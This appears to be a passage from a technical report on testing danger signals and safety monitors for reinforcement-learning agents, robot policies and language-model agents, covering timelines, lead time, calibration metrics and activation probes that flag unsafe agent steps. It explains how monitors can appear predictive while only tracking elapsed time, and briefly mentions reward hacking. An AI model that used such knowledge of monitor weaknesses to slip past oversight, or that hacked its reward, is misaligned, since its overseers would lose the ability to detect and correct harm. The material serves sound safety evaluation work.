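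Whether a decision counts as harmful depends on the default it is compared with. A drug may be harmless compared with no treatment but harmful compared with the standard drug. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo as the default for measuring the harm of a medicine, and normal clinical practice for measuring the harm of negligence. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default level of utility as the standard of comparison. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies the same kind of comparison to an AI's internal model of the world, which gives the harm the AI expects from its decision. If the internal model is wrong, the expected harm can differ from the harm the decision would actually do.

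Even with a default in place, ordinary data may not be enough to determine the amount of harm, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without the treatment. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define a *harm rate*, the share of people for whom an action turns out worse than a reference action. They show that it depends on how strongly a person's two possible outcomes are correlated, which cannot be learned from any amount of such data. If outcomes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 under either action, and the new action is better by 1 on average, their formula gives a harm rate of 24 percent when the two outcomes are unrelated and about 1 percent when their correlation is 0.9. They recommend reporting the harm rate over a range of plausible correlations.

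In a simulator, a tester can do better by running both actions from the same saved state with the same random numbers. This produces both outcomes for each case, so the tester can directly count how often the agent's choice made things worse. The comparison is valid only if the shared random numbers represent things the choice would not have affected, such as the wind on the ledge.

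## Plotting the signal and the hazard on one timeline

After measuring the danger separately, the tester records it beside the danger signal at every step of an episode. This record, called a *state timeline*, shows whether the signal rises before, with or after the danger.

Each row covers one step and records the signal, the distance to the hazard, whether the agent is exposed, the action it takes, any harm, and any intervention by a person or a safety system. If the tester has run restart rollouts from that step, the row also records the resulting policy risk. If each reading appears even one row too early, a signal that merely coincides with danger will seem to predict it. Averaging each reading with later ones to smooth the signal has the same effect.

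### A ten-step example

Suppose an agent walks towards a pit, stays beside it for three steps and walks away. Nearness is 5 minus the distance, and the agent is exposed when the distance is 1. The table shows three invented signals. The early signal equals the nearness two steps later, the late signal equals the nearness two steps earlier, and the clock just counts steps. (To fill in the ends, assume that the agent stands at a distance of 5 before and after the episode.)

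| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the pit | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Nearness | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Early signal | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Late signal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Clock | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

If an alarm sounds when a signal reaches 4, the early signal triggers it at step 3, two steps before exposure begins, so it anticipates the danger. A signal equal to the nearness would trigger it at step 5, when exposure begins, so it would coincide with the danger. The late signal triggers it at step 7, the last step of exposure, so it only reacts. A signal that reacts may help explain an accident, but it comes too late to keep the agent away from the pit.

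Correlating each signal with nearness at the same step doesn't show these differences. The late signal correlates at 0.52, the early signal at 0.34 and the clock at 0.31. The early signal is the most useful of the three, but its correlation is only slightly higher than that of the clock, which has no information about the pit. The clock correlates this well only because the agent is nearer the pit, on average, in the second half of the episode. The clock also reaches 4 one step before exposure begins, so it seems to give a warning.

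Harm often ends the episode, which makes the problem worse. If the agent fell in at step 7 and the record stopped there, the correlation between the clock and nearness to the hazard would be 0.95.

### Ruling out a clock

One remedy is to compare the signal with the hazard at several delays. The early signal correlates perfectly with the hazard's nearness two steps later, over the eight steps where both values exist. At that delay, the clock's correlation falls to −0.39 and the late signal's to −0.52.

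A second is a *time-only baseline*, which predicts the hazard from the step number alone. The crudest version is a rising counter. A better one uses the average nearness at each step in other episodes, which can fall as well as rise. A danger signal should predict the hazard better than this baseline does, or improve the baseline's prediction when added to it.

The tester can also break the link between the signal and the hazard and see whether the correlation remains. One way is to shift the whole signal by some number of steps, wrapping the end round to the start. This is better than shuffling individual steps, which also destroys the signal's smoothness, because any two smooth curves can correlate by accident. In the example, three of the nine possible shifts give the clock a higher correlation than the true alignment does, up to 0.77, so its 0.31 is not evidence that it tracks the hazard.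 If the episode ends in a fall, wrapping makes little sense, and the tester can instead pair the signal with the hazard record from another episode of the same length. This swap should weaken the correlation for a signal that responds to the hazard. It leaves a clock's correlation unchanged, because a clock reads the same in every episode.

Finally, the tester should count episodes, not steps, as the independent units, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. If someone treated 100 ten-step episodes as 1,000 separate observations, a correlation of 0.31 would lie about ten standard errors from zero. It is safer to compute one result per episode, such as a correlation or a warning time, and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole episodes. This prevents false confidence, but it doesn't reveal whether the signal only tracks elapsed time. If the agent reaches the pit at about the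 fifth step of every run, a signal that only tracks time will correlate with nearness to the pit in all of them.

### Aligning episodes and choosing comparisons

Harm comes at a different step in each episode, so averaging by step number blurs the signal that precedes it. The tester can instead set step zero at the moment of harm or first exposure and average the signal at each step before it. The plot should show how many episodes contribute to each point, because short episodes have no data for the earliest steps. It should also show some individual episodes, because if the signal jumps suddenly in each one, but at a different moment in the last ten steps, the average will rise smoothly and look like gradual anticipation.

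An episode without harm has no moment of harm to align on, so the tester can match it to a harmful episode with the same task and a similar starting state, then read the signal after the same number of steps in both, if possible at a similar distance from the hazard. Matching on distance shows whether the signal adds information beyond proximity. Matching on elapsed time follows *landmark analysis*, a method from survival statistics that compares only subjects still at risk at a fixed time. *EgoOddball* (2026) applies this idea to robot alarms, using a common observation window to test whether a monitor's measured performance comes from observing the robot or only from the passage of time.

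Matching on time has a drawback. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that the successful runs still going at a late step are the slow ones, so they are not a random sample of successes. A signal that separates these slow runs from failures may not work as well at earlier steps.

### Lead time, missed events and false alarms

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines two times. The *detection time* is the first step at which a robot's failure score reaches its threshold. The *failure time* is the step at which the robot makes an obvious mistake or stalls so badly that someone needs to step in. *Lead time* is the failure time minus the detection time, with the time of harm replacing the failure time where harm and failure differ. An event is *missed* if no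 alarm comes by then, even if one comes later. A *false alarm* is an alarm in an episode without harm.

Lead time and missed hazards should be reported together with false alarms, because an alarm that is always on has a long lead time and misses nothing. False alarms should be given as a rate per episode, since a small rate per step can add up. If each safe step had an independent 0.2 percent chance of setting off the alarm, about a third of 200-step episodes would contain a false alarm. In practice errors cluster, so the rate per step doesn't determine the rate per episode.

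Whether a lead time is long enough depends on who has to respond. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) trained a safety value for a robot arm, and this value falls below zero when failure is likely. It gave an average warning of 8.2 steps, or 410 milliseconds, and wrongly flagged 1.58 percent of safe states. That is ample time for the automatic recovery controller, which can correct an action within a single control step, but a human supervisor would struggle to use it. By contrast, the Beamrider safety margins described earlier look informative just before harm but give little or no warning a few steps earlier.

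Ahmed and Begum's timelines also show why testers should switch such a controller off while they measure lead time. With the controller off, the safety value stays negative until the task fails. If the controller is on, it corrects the arm when the value dips below zero, and the task succeeds, so a correct alarm looks the same as a false one.

*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by letting every test episode run to its end, even after the alarm. Its monitor predicts safety violations from an agent's Q-values. It rounds the Q-values to group similar states, then lists which groups the agent has visited so far. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, turns this list into a probability of violation, with a confidence interval based on how much the trees' predictions vary.

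The researchers compared an early rule, which sounds the alarm when the top of the interval reaches 50 percent, with a strict rule, which sounds it only when the bottom reaches 50 percent. They ran 1,000 test episodes of each of three tasks: keeping a cart on its track while balancing a pole, driving a weak car up a hill without crossing the left border, and driving on a simulated highway without a collision.

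| Task | Violations caught (early rule) | Average steps left at the alarm (early / strict) | False alarms (early / strict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 104.5 / 83.4 | 11 / 0 |
| Mountain-Car | 132 of 132 | 74.2 / 50.8 | 2 / 1 |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 3.1 / 3.0 | 46 / 38 |

The strict rule removed a few false alarms on each of the first two tasks, but it also shortened the warning by about 20 steps. On the highway, there was little warning to lose. The monitor missed 19 collisions, and more than half of its alarms were false.

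The long lead times on Cart-Pole and Mountain-Car need careful interpretation. In the standard versions of both tasks, only the starting position is random, and Zolfagharian and colleagues assume an agent that always takes the same action in the same state. Under those conditions, the first state determines whether the episode will end in a violation. The monitor learned to recognise such episodes well, but it did not have to predict any later chance events. Highway driving is a harder test because the outcome also depends on other cars. The list of visited groups can only grow, so it also contains some information about elapsed time. A time-only baseline would show how much of the accuracy comes from that information.

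### Failure scores inside robot policies

*SAFE* (2025) plots timelines of this kind for vision-language-action models. It trains a small network to turn a robot policy's internal features into a failure score at each step, using only labels for the outcome of each whole run. It raises a flag when the score rises above a band fitted to successful runs. The band's limit changes with time, which partly guards against a score that only tracks elapsed time. Such a score would be the same at each step in every run, so it would stay inside the band for as long as successful runs last.

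In several of the example timelines, the signal changes only after something has gone wrong. In one, the robot misses an insertion, its movements become unstable and the score then leaves the band. In two others, the robot misses its grasp but starts the placing movement anyway, and the flag comes after that. On a real arm, flags came after the policy froze or the object slipped from the gripper. The researchers also marked failure times by hand and compared them with average detection times. They concluded that flags could come before the failure, but an average cannot show how often this happened. Their average also counts each unflagged failure as a detection at the end of the run, so it mixes missed failures with late detections.

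*SAFE* also describes a timing problem that can arise in any simulator that stops when the task succeeds. In LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, a run ends when the robot finishes the task, while a failed run continues to the time limit. A score that only counted steps would therefore detect failures perfectly. One version of the *SAFE* score is especially affected by run length because it adds up an output between 0 and 1 at every step and so can never fall. For its main comparison, *SAFE* cuts every run of a task to the length of the shortest one. With runs cut this way, that version still scored a failed run above a successful one 78 percent of the time on unseen simulated tasks, compared with 74 percent for the best alternative. On unseen tasks with a real robot, no method exceeded 64 percent, and guessing would score 50 percent.

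*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* measured this problem on another part of LIBERO. Successful runs took a median of 13 planning steps and failed ones 28, and the number of planning steps alone separated the two perfectly. Scoring each run by its highest value benefits from this difference, because a longer run has more chances to produce a high value. When the researchers compared only runs that had lasted equally long, they could no longer distinguish any method from guessing. Only 14 of the 500 runs failed, so the researchers rightly treat this result as inconclusive rather than as evidence that the methods fail.

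Cutting runs to equal length removes elapsed time as a cue, but the score may still be reacting to a failure that has already happened. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore count an alarm as a success only if it comes at or before the failure time. They also trained their probe (a small network that reads the policy's features) only on steps before the failure. If the labels mark every step of a failed run as failure, or only the steps after the mistake, the probe can learn what a dropped cup looks like rather than what leads to dropping it. Every other labelling scheme they tried reduced early detection on their largest set of tasks.

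The comparison uses the share of failures flagged in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent. Random alarms would score roughly 20. On simulated skills absent from training, the probe scored 39 and the stronger *SAFE* version 30. On individual new tasks, which differed less from training, both scored 40. On an unseen task with a real robot, they scored 26 and 25, only slightly better than random. Training on the steps before failure clearly helps in some settings, but failures on unfamiliar tasks are still hard to predict.

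All of these results depend on the time marked as the start of failure. Podolinsky and colleagues used an AI model, Gemini, to mark it from video for about one cent per failed run, and any error in the mark shifts the lead time by the same amount. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) instead sets it by rule, as either the last time the robot drops the object or the time by which a fixed share of successful runs had reached a stage that the failed run never reaches, whichever comes first. The rule is easy to apply, but its second part is a deadline, so the label depends partly on elapsed time and a clock could predict it. That paper's monitor also waits for several consecutive high readings before sounding an alarm, which prevents a single noisy frame from causing a false alarm but shortens the warning.

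Other work avoids marking the moment of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) considers only whether the whole run will fail and how soon the monitor flags it. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) aims to predict failure before the time limit. Both approaches save a lot of labelling, but either can count an alarm as early even if the robot has already dropped the cup and the run simply hasn't reached its time limit.

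### Medical dead-ends

A visible failure can also come long after the last chance to prevent it. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) tried to find that last chance in hospital records. They define a *dead-end* as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment they receive, which in this report's terms means a minimum risk of 1.

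The method learns two value functions from the same records, both without discounting. Q_D uses a reward of −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, and Q_R uses +1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Each patient's total reward under Q_D is therefore −1 or 0, and the average is minus the probability of death. The optimal Q_D assumes the best available treatment at every later step, so its negative is the minimum probability of death after a given treatment in a given state.

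Fatemi and colleagues prove that this minimum is the sum of the probabilities that the treatment leads to a dead-end, that the patient dies at the next step, and that the patient avoids both but dies later despite the best treatment. In a dead-end, Q_D is −1 for every treatment. Q_R is the maximum probability of recovery. It would add no information if the estimates were perfect, but it is a useful check when they are learned.

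The data came from 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. The researchers trained both functions on three quarters of the patients and held out a fifth for testing. The records were divided into four-hour steps and contained 44 measurements and 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A red flag required Q_D at or below −0.25 and Q_R at or below 0.75. To flag a patient's state, the researchers applied these thresholds to each function's median over all 25 treatments. The table gives the share of red flags in held-out patients by time before the end of each record.

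| Hours before the end | Patient states flagged: died / survived | Treatments flagged: died / survived |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% / 0.2% | 2.7% / 0.7% |
| 24 | 10.6% / 0.1% | 12.2% / 0.6% |
| 12 | 14.7% / 0.2% | 12.8% / 0.4% |
| 4 | 22.0% / 0.3% | 20.1% / 0.5% |

The figures for survivors are the false-positive rates. They stay very low while the flags on dying patients increase, so a red flag strongly indicates a high risk of death. But red flags are rare. The 2.7 percent at 48 hours represents at most seven patients, and even four hours before the end, 78 percent of those who died had no red flag on their state. The threshold, a Q_D of −0.25, means an estimated minimum risk of death of 25 percent, whereas a literal dead-end would mean 100 percent.

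Fatemi and colleagues then aligned 77 survivors and 74 non-survivors on their first red or yellow flag (yellow is a looser warning). The two groups had similar estimated values and organ failure scores before the flag, but diverged afterwards. The values began to fall 4 to 8 hours before the flag, just as doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors, and the treatments they gave had worse estimated values than the best five of the 25 options. The researchers conclude that the choice of treatment may help push patients into dead-ends.

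The divergence after the flag is informative, but the fall before it is partly an artifact of aligning patients on the moment the signal crosses its threshold. The signal must be falling at that moment, whatever it measures. The values also improved slightly after the flag, which the researchers suggest may reflect the change in treatment. Some recovery would be likely anyway, since unusually low readings tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The stronger treatment may not have caused the fall in value, because doctors give more of it to patients who are getting worse.

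The dead-end label remains unconfirmed because it is a claim about treatments that nobody tried. A flagged patient who dies may have been in a true dead-end, or a different treatment might have saved them, so deaths cannot prove the label, although a single survival disproves it. For treatments that doctors rarely or never gave in a similar state, the network has to extrapolate. The paper's guarantees for learned values depend on assumptions that the researchers say may not hold for neural networks, and they warn against reading red flags as exact dead-ends. Some records also end when the family or doctors withdraw life support, and in those cases the signal may partly predict the judgement that a patient is beyond help.

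In a simulator, designers can know where the dead-ends are. The researchers built a grid in which one region carries the agent to a "death gate" whatever it does. Q_D was close to −1 throughout that region, apart from a few errors from incomplete training. The method can therefore find dead-ends when an agent is free to try every action, which is not the case in a hospital.

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) presents a later version that uses return distributions, replacing the average return with the conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes. With this change, flags came about 10 hours earlier on average in 6,188 sepsis patients from a newer database, and three steps earlier in the simulated grid.

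Earlier flags alone are weak evidence of a better signal. A score that averages only the worst outcomes can never be above the overall average, so it tends to cross a fixed threshold sooner. Flags also came earlier for survivors, by a similar amount. Stronger evidence comes from comparing scores across all thresholds, where the new method scored a patient who died worse than a survivor 79 percent of the time, against 66 percent for the original. Much of this gain doesn't require a distribution, since the original method reached 77 percent with only an added penalty that discourages optimism about rarely tried treatments.

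The new score also loses the exact meaning of the old one. Each patient's return is still −1 or 0. If the minimum risk of death is 10 percent, the worst tenth of outcomes are all deaths, so their exact average is −1, the same as in a true dead-end. At 5 percent, the average is −0.5. A doctor who read the negative of this score as a probability of death would overstate the risk tenfold in both cases.

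## Does the signal rank states correctly, and are its numbers right?

A timeline shows how a signal behaves around one hazard. To judge the signal more generally, a tester collects many states, records whether harm followed each one within the chosen horizon, and checks two properties, since a signal can have one without the other. *Discrimination* is how well the signal ranks dangerous states above safe ones. *Calibration* is how closely its probabilities match the observed frequencies of harm. For example, harm should follow one in five of the states with a reading of 0.2.

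Suppose the tester has 10,000 states, of which 100 precede harm. The signal is 0.8 in 90 of those 100 states and in 5 percent of the other 9,900. It is 0 everywhere else. If a signal of 0.8 sets off an alarm, the tester gets 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, or 585 in total.

### Measuring the ranking

*Recall*, the share of dangerous states that set off the alarm, is 90 percent here. *Precision*, the share of alarms that are right, is 90 out of 585, or about 15 percent. Most alarms are false because safe states outnumber dangerous ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on safe states produces many false alarms.

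Recall and precision depend on the alarm threshold, whereas the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) covers every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous state has a higher reading than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, the dangerous state has the higher reading in 85.5 percent of pairs and ties in 14 percent, so the AUROC is 0.925. The figures Wang reported, 97 percent for the collision predictor and 60 percent for model disagreement, are also AUROCs.

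The AUROC does not depend on how rare danger is. If half of the 10,000 states were dangerous, the signal would still have an AUROC of 0.925, but 95 percent of its alarms would be right. The *AUPRC* (area under the precision-recall curve) does depend on rarity. It is the average precision as the threshold falls and recall rises from 0 to 1. An uninformative signal has an AUPRC equal to the *base rate*, the share of states that are dangerous. The example signal has an AUPRC of about 0.14, which is 14 times the base rate of 0.01. If half the states were dangerous, 0.14 would be well below the 0.5 of an uninformative signal, so an AUPRC means little unless the base rate is reported with it.

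Some researchers change the base rate before testing. In *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2024) predicted from camera images whether a simulated car would stay on its track. They resampled the training and test data to contain equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, because the balance otherwise changed with how far ahead they predicted. Their main measure was the *F1 score*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The signal in the example above would have an F1 score of 0.92 on a balanced test set but 0.26 on the original states, so a score from a balanced test is a poor guide to performance where danger is rare.

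### Measuring the probabilities

To draw a *reliability diagram*, the tester sorts the states into bins by their reading, then plots the share of states in each bin that led to harm against the bin's average reading. The points for a calibrated signal lie on the diagonal. The example signal has one point at a reading of 0.8 and a harm rate of 0.15, far below the diagonal, and another very close to zero on both axes. When harm is rare, bins with equal numbers of states usually work better than bins of equal width, because equal-width bins can leave almost no states in the high bins.

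The *expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\,\left|\bar{p}_j - \bar{y}_j\right|$$

Here n_j is the number of states in bin j, n is the total number of states, p̄_j is the average reading in the bin, and ȳ_j is the share of the bin's states that led to harm. The example signal has an ECE of only 0.039, even though its alarms overstate the risk fivefold, because 94 percent of the states set off no alarm and their reading of 0 is almost right.

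The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between each reading p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 if harm followed and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and the score reflects both discrimination and calibration. The example signal scores 0.033, which is much worse than the 0.0099 scored by a useless signal that gives 0.01 in every state. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without the score of a constant forecast at the base rate for comparison.

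Whether calibration matters depends on how people use the signal. An inspector who can review only the 100 highest readings each day needs a good ranking and can ignore the numbers. An operator deciding whether the risk justifies stopping the agent needs accurate numbers. Suppose that stopping the agent always prevents the harm but is itself a fifth as bad. Stopping is then worthwhile only if the risk exceeds 20 percent. An operator who trusted a reading of 0.8 would stop the agent in all 585 states, even though the actual risk in them is about 15 percent.

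### What recalibration can fix

*Recalibration* uses data not used to train the signal to replace each reading with one that better matches observed frequencies. *Histogram binning* replaces a reading with the harm rate in its bin. *Temperature scaling* divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. *Isotonic regression* fits a step function that never decreases as the original reading rises. In the example, any method that fits the observed rates would turn 0.8 into 0.154 and 0 into 0.001.

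| | Original signal | After recalibration | Constant reading of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.5 |
| AUPRC | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| ECE | 0.039 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.033 | 0.0086 | 0.0099 |

Recalibration makes the numbers right without improving the ranking. The 90 dangerous states and 495 safe ones that shared a reading of 0.8 now share a reading of 0.154, so the signal still can't separate them. A constant reading equal to the base rate is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which states are dangerous. Recalibration also holds only for the policy and base rate that produced the data, so if the agent becomes more careful, the corrected readings will be too high.

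Many papers use "calibrate" to mean choosing an alarm threshold, which doesn't make the readings accurate. Shithil and Liu calibrated their thresholds in this sense. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) did the same for two controllers, using 50 runs in which a robot spilled rice. Both thresholds were set to accept at most 12 percent of unsafe runs as safe, but they came out at predicted failure probabilities of 0.02 and 0.24, so the same predicted probability meant different things for the two controllers.

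### Calibrated predictions from world models

*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) tested recalibration on safety predictions from camera images, using a simulated racing car, a simulated pole on a cart, and a small physical car that had to stay in its lane. In the paper's world-model designs, an encoder compresses each image into latent variables, a forecaster predicts those variables some steps ahead, and an evaluator estimates the probability that the predicted state is safe. Other designs estimate safety directly from past images.

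The researchers tried seven recalibration methods on held-out data and kept the one with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). ECE fell in 71 of the 72 comparisons, which covered eight designs, three tasks and three horizons. For one network that predicted the pole's safety 30 steps ahead, ECE fell from 0.74 to 0.006. The physical car was harder, and at its longest horizon, 90 steps, four of the eight designs still had an ECE above 0.1.

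Predictors could be well calibrated and still be poor at telling safe futures from unsafe ones. The best world-model design for the racing car had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.001 after recalibration at both 60 and 180 steps, yet it labeled 18 percent of unsafe cases safe at 60 steps and 36 percent at 180. Another world-model design had an ECE of 0.0007 at 180 steps but a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. ECE can be low despite such errors because overestimates and underestimates in the same bin cancel out.

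Mao and colleagues also computed an error bound for each bin. They repeatedly resampled the bin, measured the gap between its average prediction and its observed frequency each time, and set the bound at a value that about 95 percent of the gaps did not exceed. On test data the bounds held 96 to 99 percent of the time, so the method works as intended. The average bound was 0.09 for the racing car, 0.04 for the pole and 0.06 for the physical car. With a bound of 0.09, a predicted 95 percent chance of staying safe could mean a risk anywhere from 0 to 14 percent. That range is too wide for rare harms. It also covers only the bin's average, so the risk in a particular state could lie outside it.

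### Critics that overestimate on purpose

Some danger signals are miscalibrated by design. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, wanted a safety critic that would err on the side of caution while an agent was still learning. They added a term to the critic's usual training loss:

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded}}[Q_C(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[Q_C(s,a)]\right)$$

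Here Q_C is the critic's estimate of the probability of failure. The first average is over actions in the training data, and the second is over actions the current policy would choose in the same states. Minimizing this term raises the estimates for the policy's actions and lowers them for the recorded ones, and the weight α controls how strongly. The agent samples actions until it finds one with an estimate below a threshold. If it finds none in 100 tries, it takes the action with the lowest estimate.

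Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability of failure after each policy update, and this limit falls as the critic's average overestimate grows. In five simulated robot tasks, their method cut catastrophic failures during training by up to 50 percent compared with earlier methods. This is good evidence that caution helps, but the critic's output still shouldn't be quoted as a probability.

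A tester can't correct a conservative critic's overestimate of danger by subtracting a constant. The term added to make the critic conservative depends only on differences between estimates, so it raises some estimates relative to others. The critic can therefore rank a safe but untried action as more dangerous than a familiar risky one, and recalibration that preserves the ranking can't fix that. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared a conservative critic with the true safety value on a system simple enough for that value to be known. The critic understated safety, as intended, but by different amounts in different states.

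*EigenSafe* (2025) argues more broadly that common safety critics are not calibrated to the probability of staying safe, which can make policies too cautious. One remedy is to label the output as a bound. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) calls its output a conservative probability of remaining safe over a fixed number of steps. A tester should then check that the observed safety rate is at least as high as the output in every bin, and report how much higher it is.

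### The Uncertain Safety Critic

If a critic overestimates danger almost everywhere, its estimates can't guide the agent to safety. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Uncertain Safety Critic, which is designed to concentrate caution where it is needed. The critic predicts total future cost, such as the cost of touching hazards, rather than the probability of failure. The method estimates the critic's uncertainty about each training example from how sensitive the critic's parameters are to that example. It pushes harder towards caution when uncertainty is greater, and doubles the push if the predicted cost is above average. It then moves the estimates for the most uncertain examples towards the costs of similar examples with lower uncertainty.

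The paper reports about 40 percent fewer safety violations and about 83 percent less error in the *cost gradients*, which show how predicted cost changes from one place to another. The 40 percent comes from a task in which a car must press a button while avoiding hazards. Average cost per episode fell 37 percent, from 9.50 for an agent with no safety mechanism to 6.02. Agents with the standard critic and the conservative critic had even lower costs on that task, 5.96 and 5.57, but earned less reward. In ten runs after training, the agent with the standard critic had no cost but pressed the button only half the time. An agent can therefore have a low cost because it avoids its task, so a low cost is weak evidence that the danger signal is accurate.

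The 83 percent figure comes from one task, in which a car must reach a goal among 20 hazards. The mean squared error of the gradients was 0.58 for the standard critic, 1.95 for the conservative critic and 0.10 for the new one. But the conservative critic had the smallest error on another measure, how well predicted costs separate hazardous regions from safe ones.

The gradient result depends on the "true" gradients, but neither the paper nor its shorter conference version (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) explains how the researchers obtained them. A map of the hazards' positions would give steep gradients at their edges and none elsewhere. A map of the agent's future cost, measured with restart rollouts, would change more gradually and would depend on the policy. The paper describes its measure as alignment with the "true hazard boundaries", which suggests a map of positions. If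 so, the result shows that the critic locates hazards well, but not that it predicts the agent's future cost.

Bethell and colleagues also call the critic's uncertainty well calibrated because its errors tend to grow as its uncertainty grows. That trend shows discrimination, but to show calibration they would need to compare the size of the critic's predicted errors with the size of its actual errors.

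### Splitting by episode and beating simple baselines

All these measures overstate the signal's quality if the test data overlap with the training data. A random split of states puts near-copies of the training examples in the test set, because neighbouring states are so alike. A network can then score well by recognising the episode. The tester should instead assign each whole episode to only one of training, recalibration or testing. Mao and colleagues, whose error bounds depend on the same principle, state that each of their examples comes from an independent trajectory.

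As with timelines, the margin of error depends on the number of episodes, not the number of states. If the 100 dangerous states in the example were independent, a recall of 90 percent would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 83 to 94 percent. But if they came from ten episodes with ten dangerous states each, and the signal missed one episode completely, the recall would effectively be nine out of ten episodes, with an interval of about 60 to 98 percent.

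Next, the tester should compare the signal with a simpler alarm, such as one that goes off whenever a hazard is within two metres. Suppose this alarm catches 88 of the 100 dangerous states and also flags 5 percent of the safe ones. The learned signal then catches only two more dangerous states. As with the time-only baseline, the tester can check whether adding the signal to distance improves predictions on held-out episodes. If it doesn't, the result would show that the signal tracks proximity and gives no further information about risk. The signal may still be useful if the agent has only a camera and nobody can measure the distance directly.

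In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) ran an early test of this kind on agents' internals. Their agents played Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The researchers marked one empty tile in each puzzle and predicted whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The tile was harmless, but a tester could use the same method for a dangerous one. The baseline predictor received only the current state and action, while the others also received information from inside the agent.

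Two of the agents planned by simulating future moves, and access to their plans clearly improved the predictions. The other two had no explicit plan, and adding their hidden activations did not improve predictions about the tile. The researchers suggest that these agents may have ignored the tile because it had no effect on their reward. Likewise, if a real hazard doesn't affect an agent's reward, the agent's internals may contain little information about it, and a predictor given only the scene may do as well as one that is also given the internals.

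### Detecting harmful runs from a language model's activations

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, used several of these safeguards to test a danger signal for language-model agents. A separate language model with fixed parameters reads the record of an agent's messages and tool calls. A probe trained on that model's activations, rather than the agent's, then estimates the probability that the record contains an unsafe step.

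The researchers first built 180 pairs of records that were identical except for the description of the tool the agent called. In one pair, the agent sends a username and password to a tool. The unsafe version shortens the names of the two inputs to single letters and removes their descriptions, so nothing shows which input is for the password. The researchers measured the share of pairs in which the unsafe record scored higher, a paired version of the AUROC. They also tested three *guard models*, language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe. The guards' own outputs did no better than guessing, but a direction in their activations ranked up to 94 percent of pairs correctly, and up to 98 percent in general-purpose models.

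That direction might just have been responding to a badly written tool description. To rule this out, Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to a tool that the agent never used. The edited record scored higher than the original in only 54 percent of pairs, close to chance. This is strong evidence that the direction responds to the tool the agent uses. But nobody reran the agents after the edits, so the labels mark a hazard in the setup, not an observed harm.

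The main test used 9,487 records from six benchmarks, and 42 percent of the records were unsafe. Records with the same scenario and user request all went into either the training data or the test data. The table gives the average *macro-F1* in percent, where macro-F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for the unsafe and safe classes. The probes here read the activations of the model Qwen3-4B.

| | Probes trained on part of every benchmark | Each benchmark left out of probe training in turn |
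|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG, the strongest guard (as released) | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| Single probe | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Refined probes across several layers | 86.2 | 65.7 |

The refined probes led by 24 points when they had trained on part of every benchmark and by less than 5 when the benchmark was new. Most of the lead therefore came from learning the particular records and labelling rules of each benchmark. The result of retraining the whole of Qwen3-4B on the same data supports this conclusion. The retrained model scored 84.2, better than the single probe and slightly worse than the refined ones. A later section covers changes of setting more fully, including a study of activations linked to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

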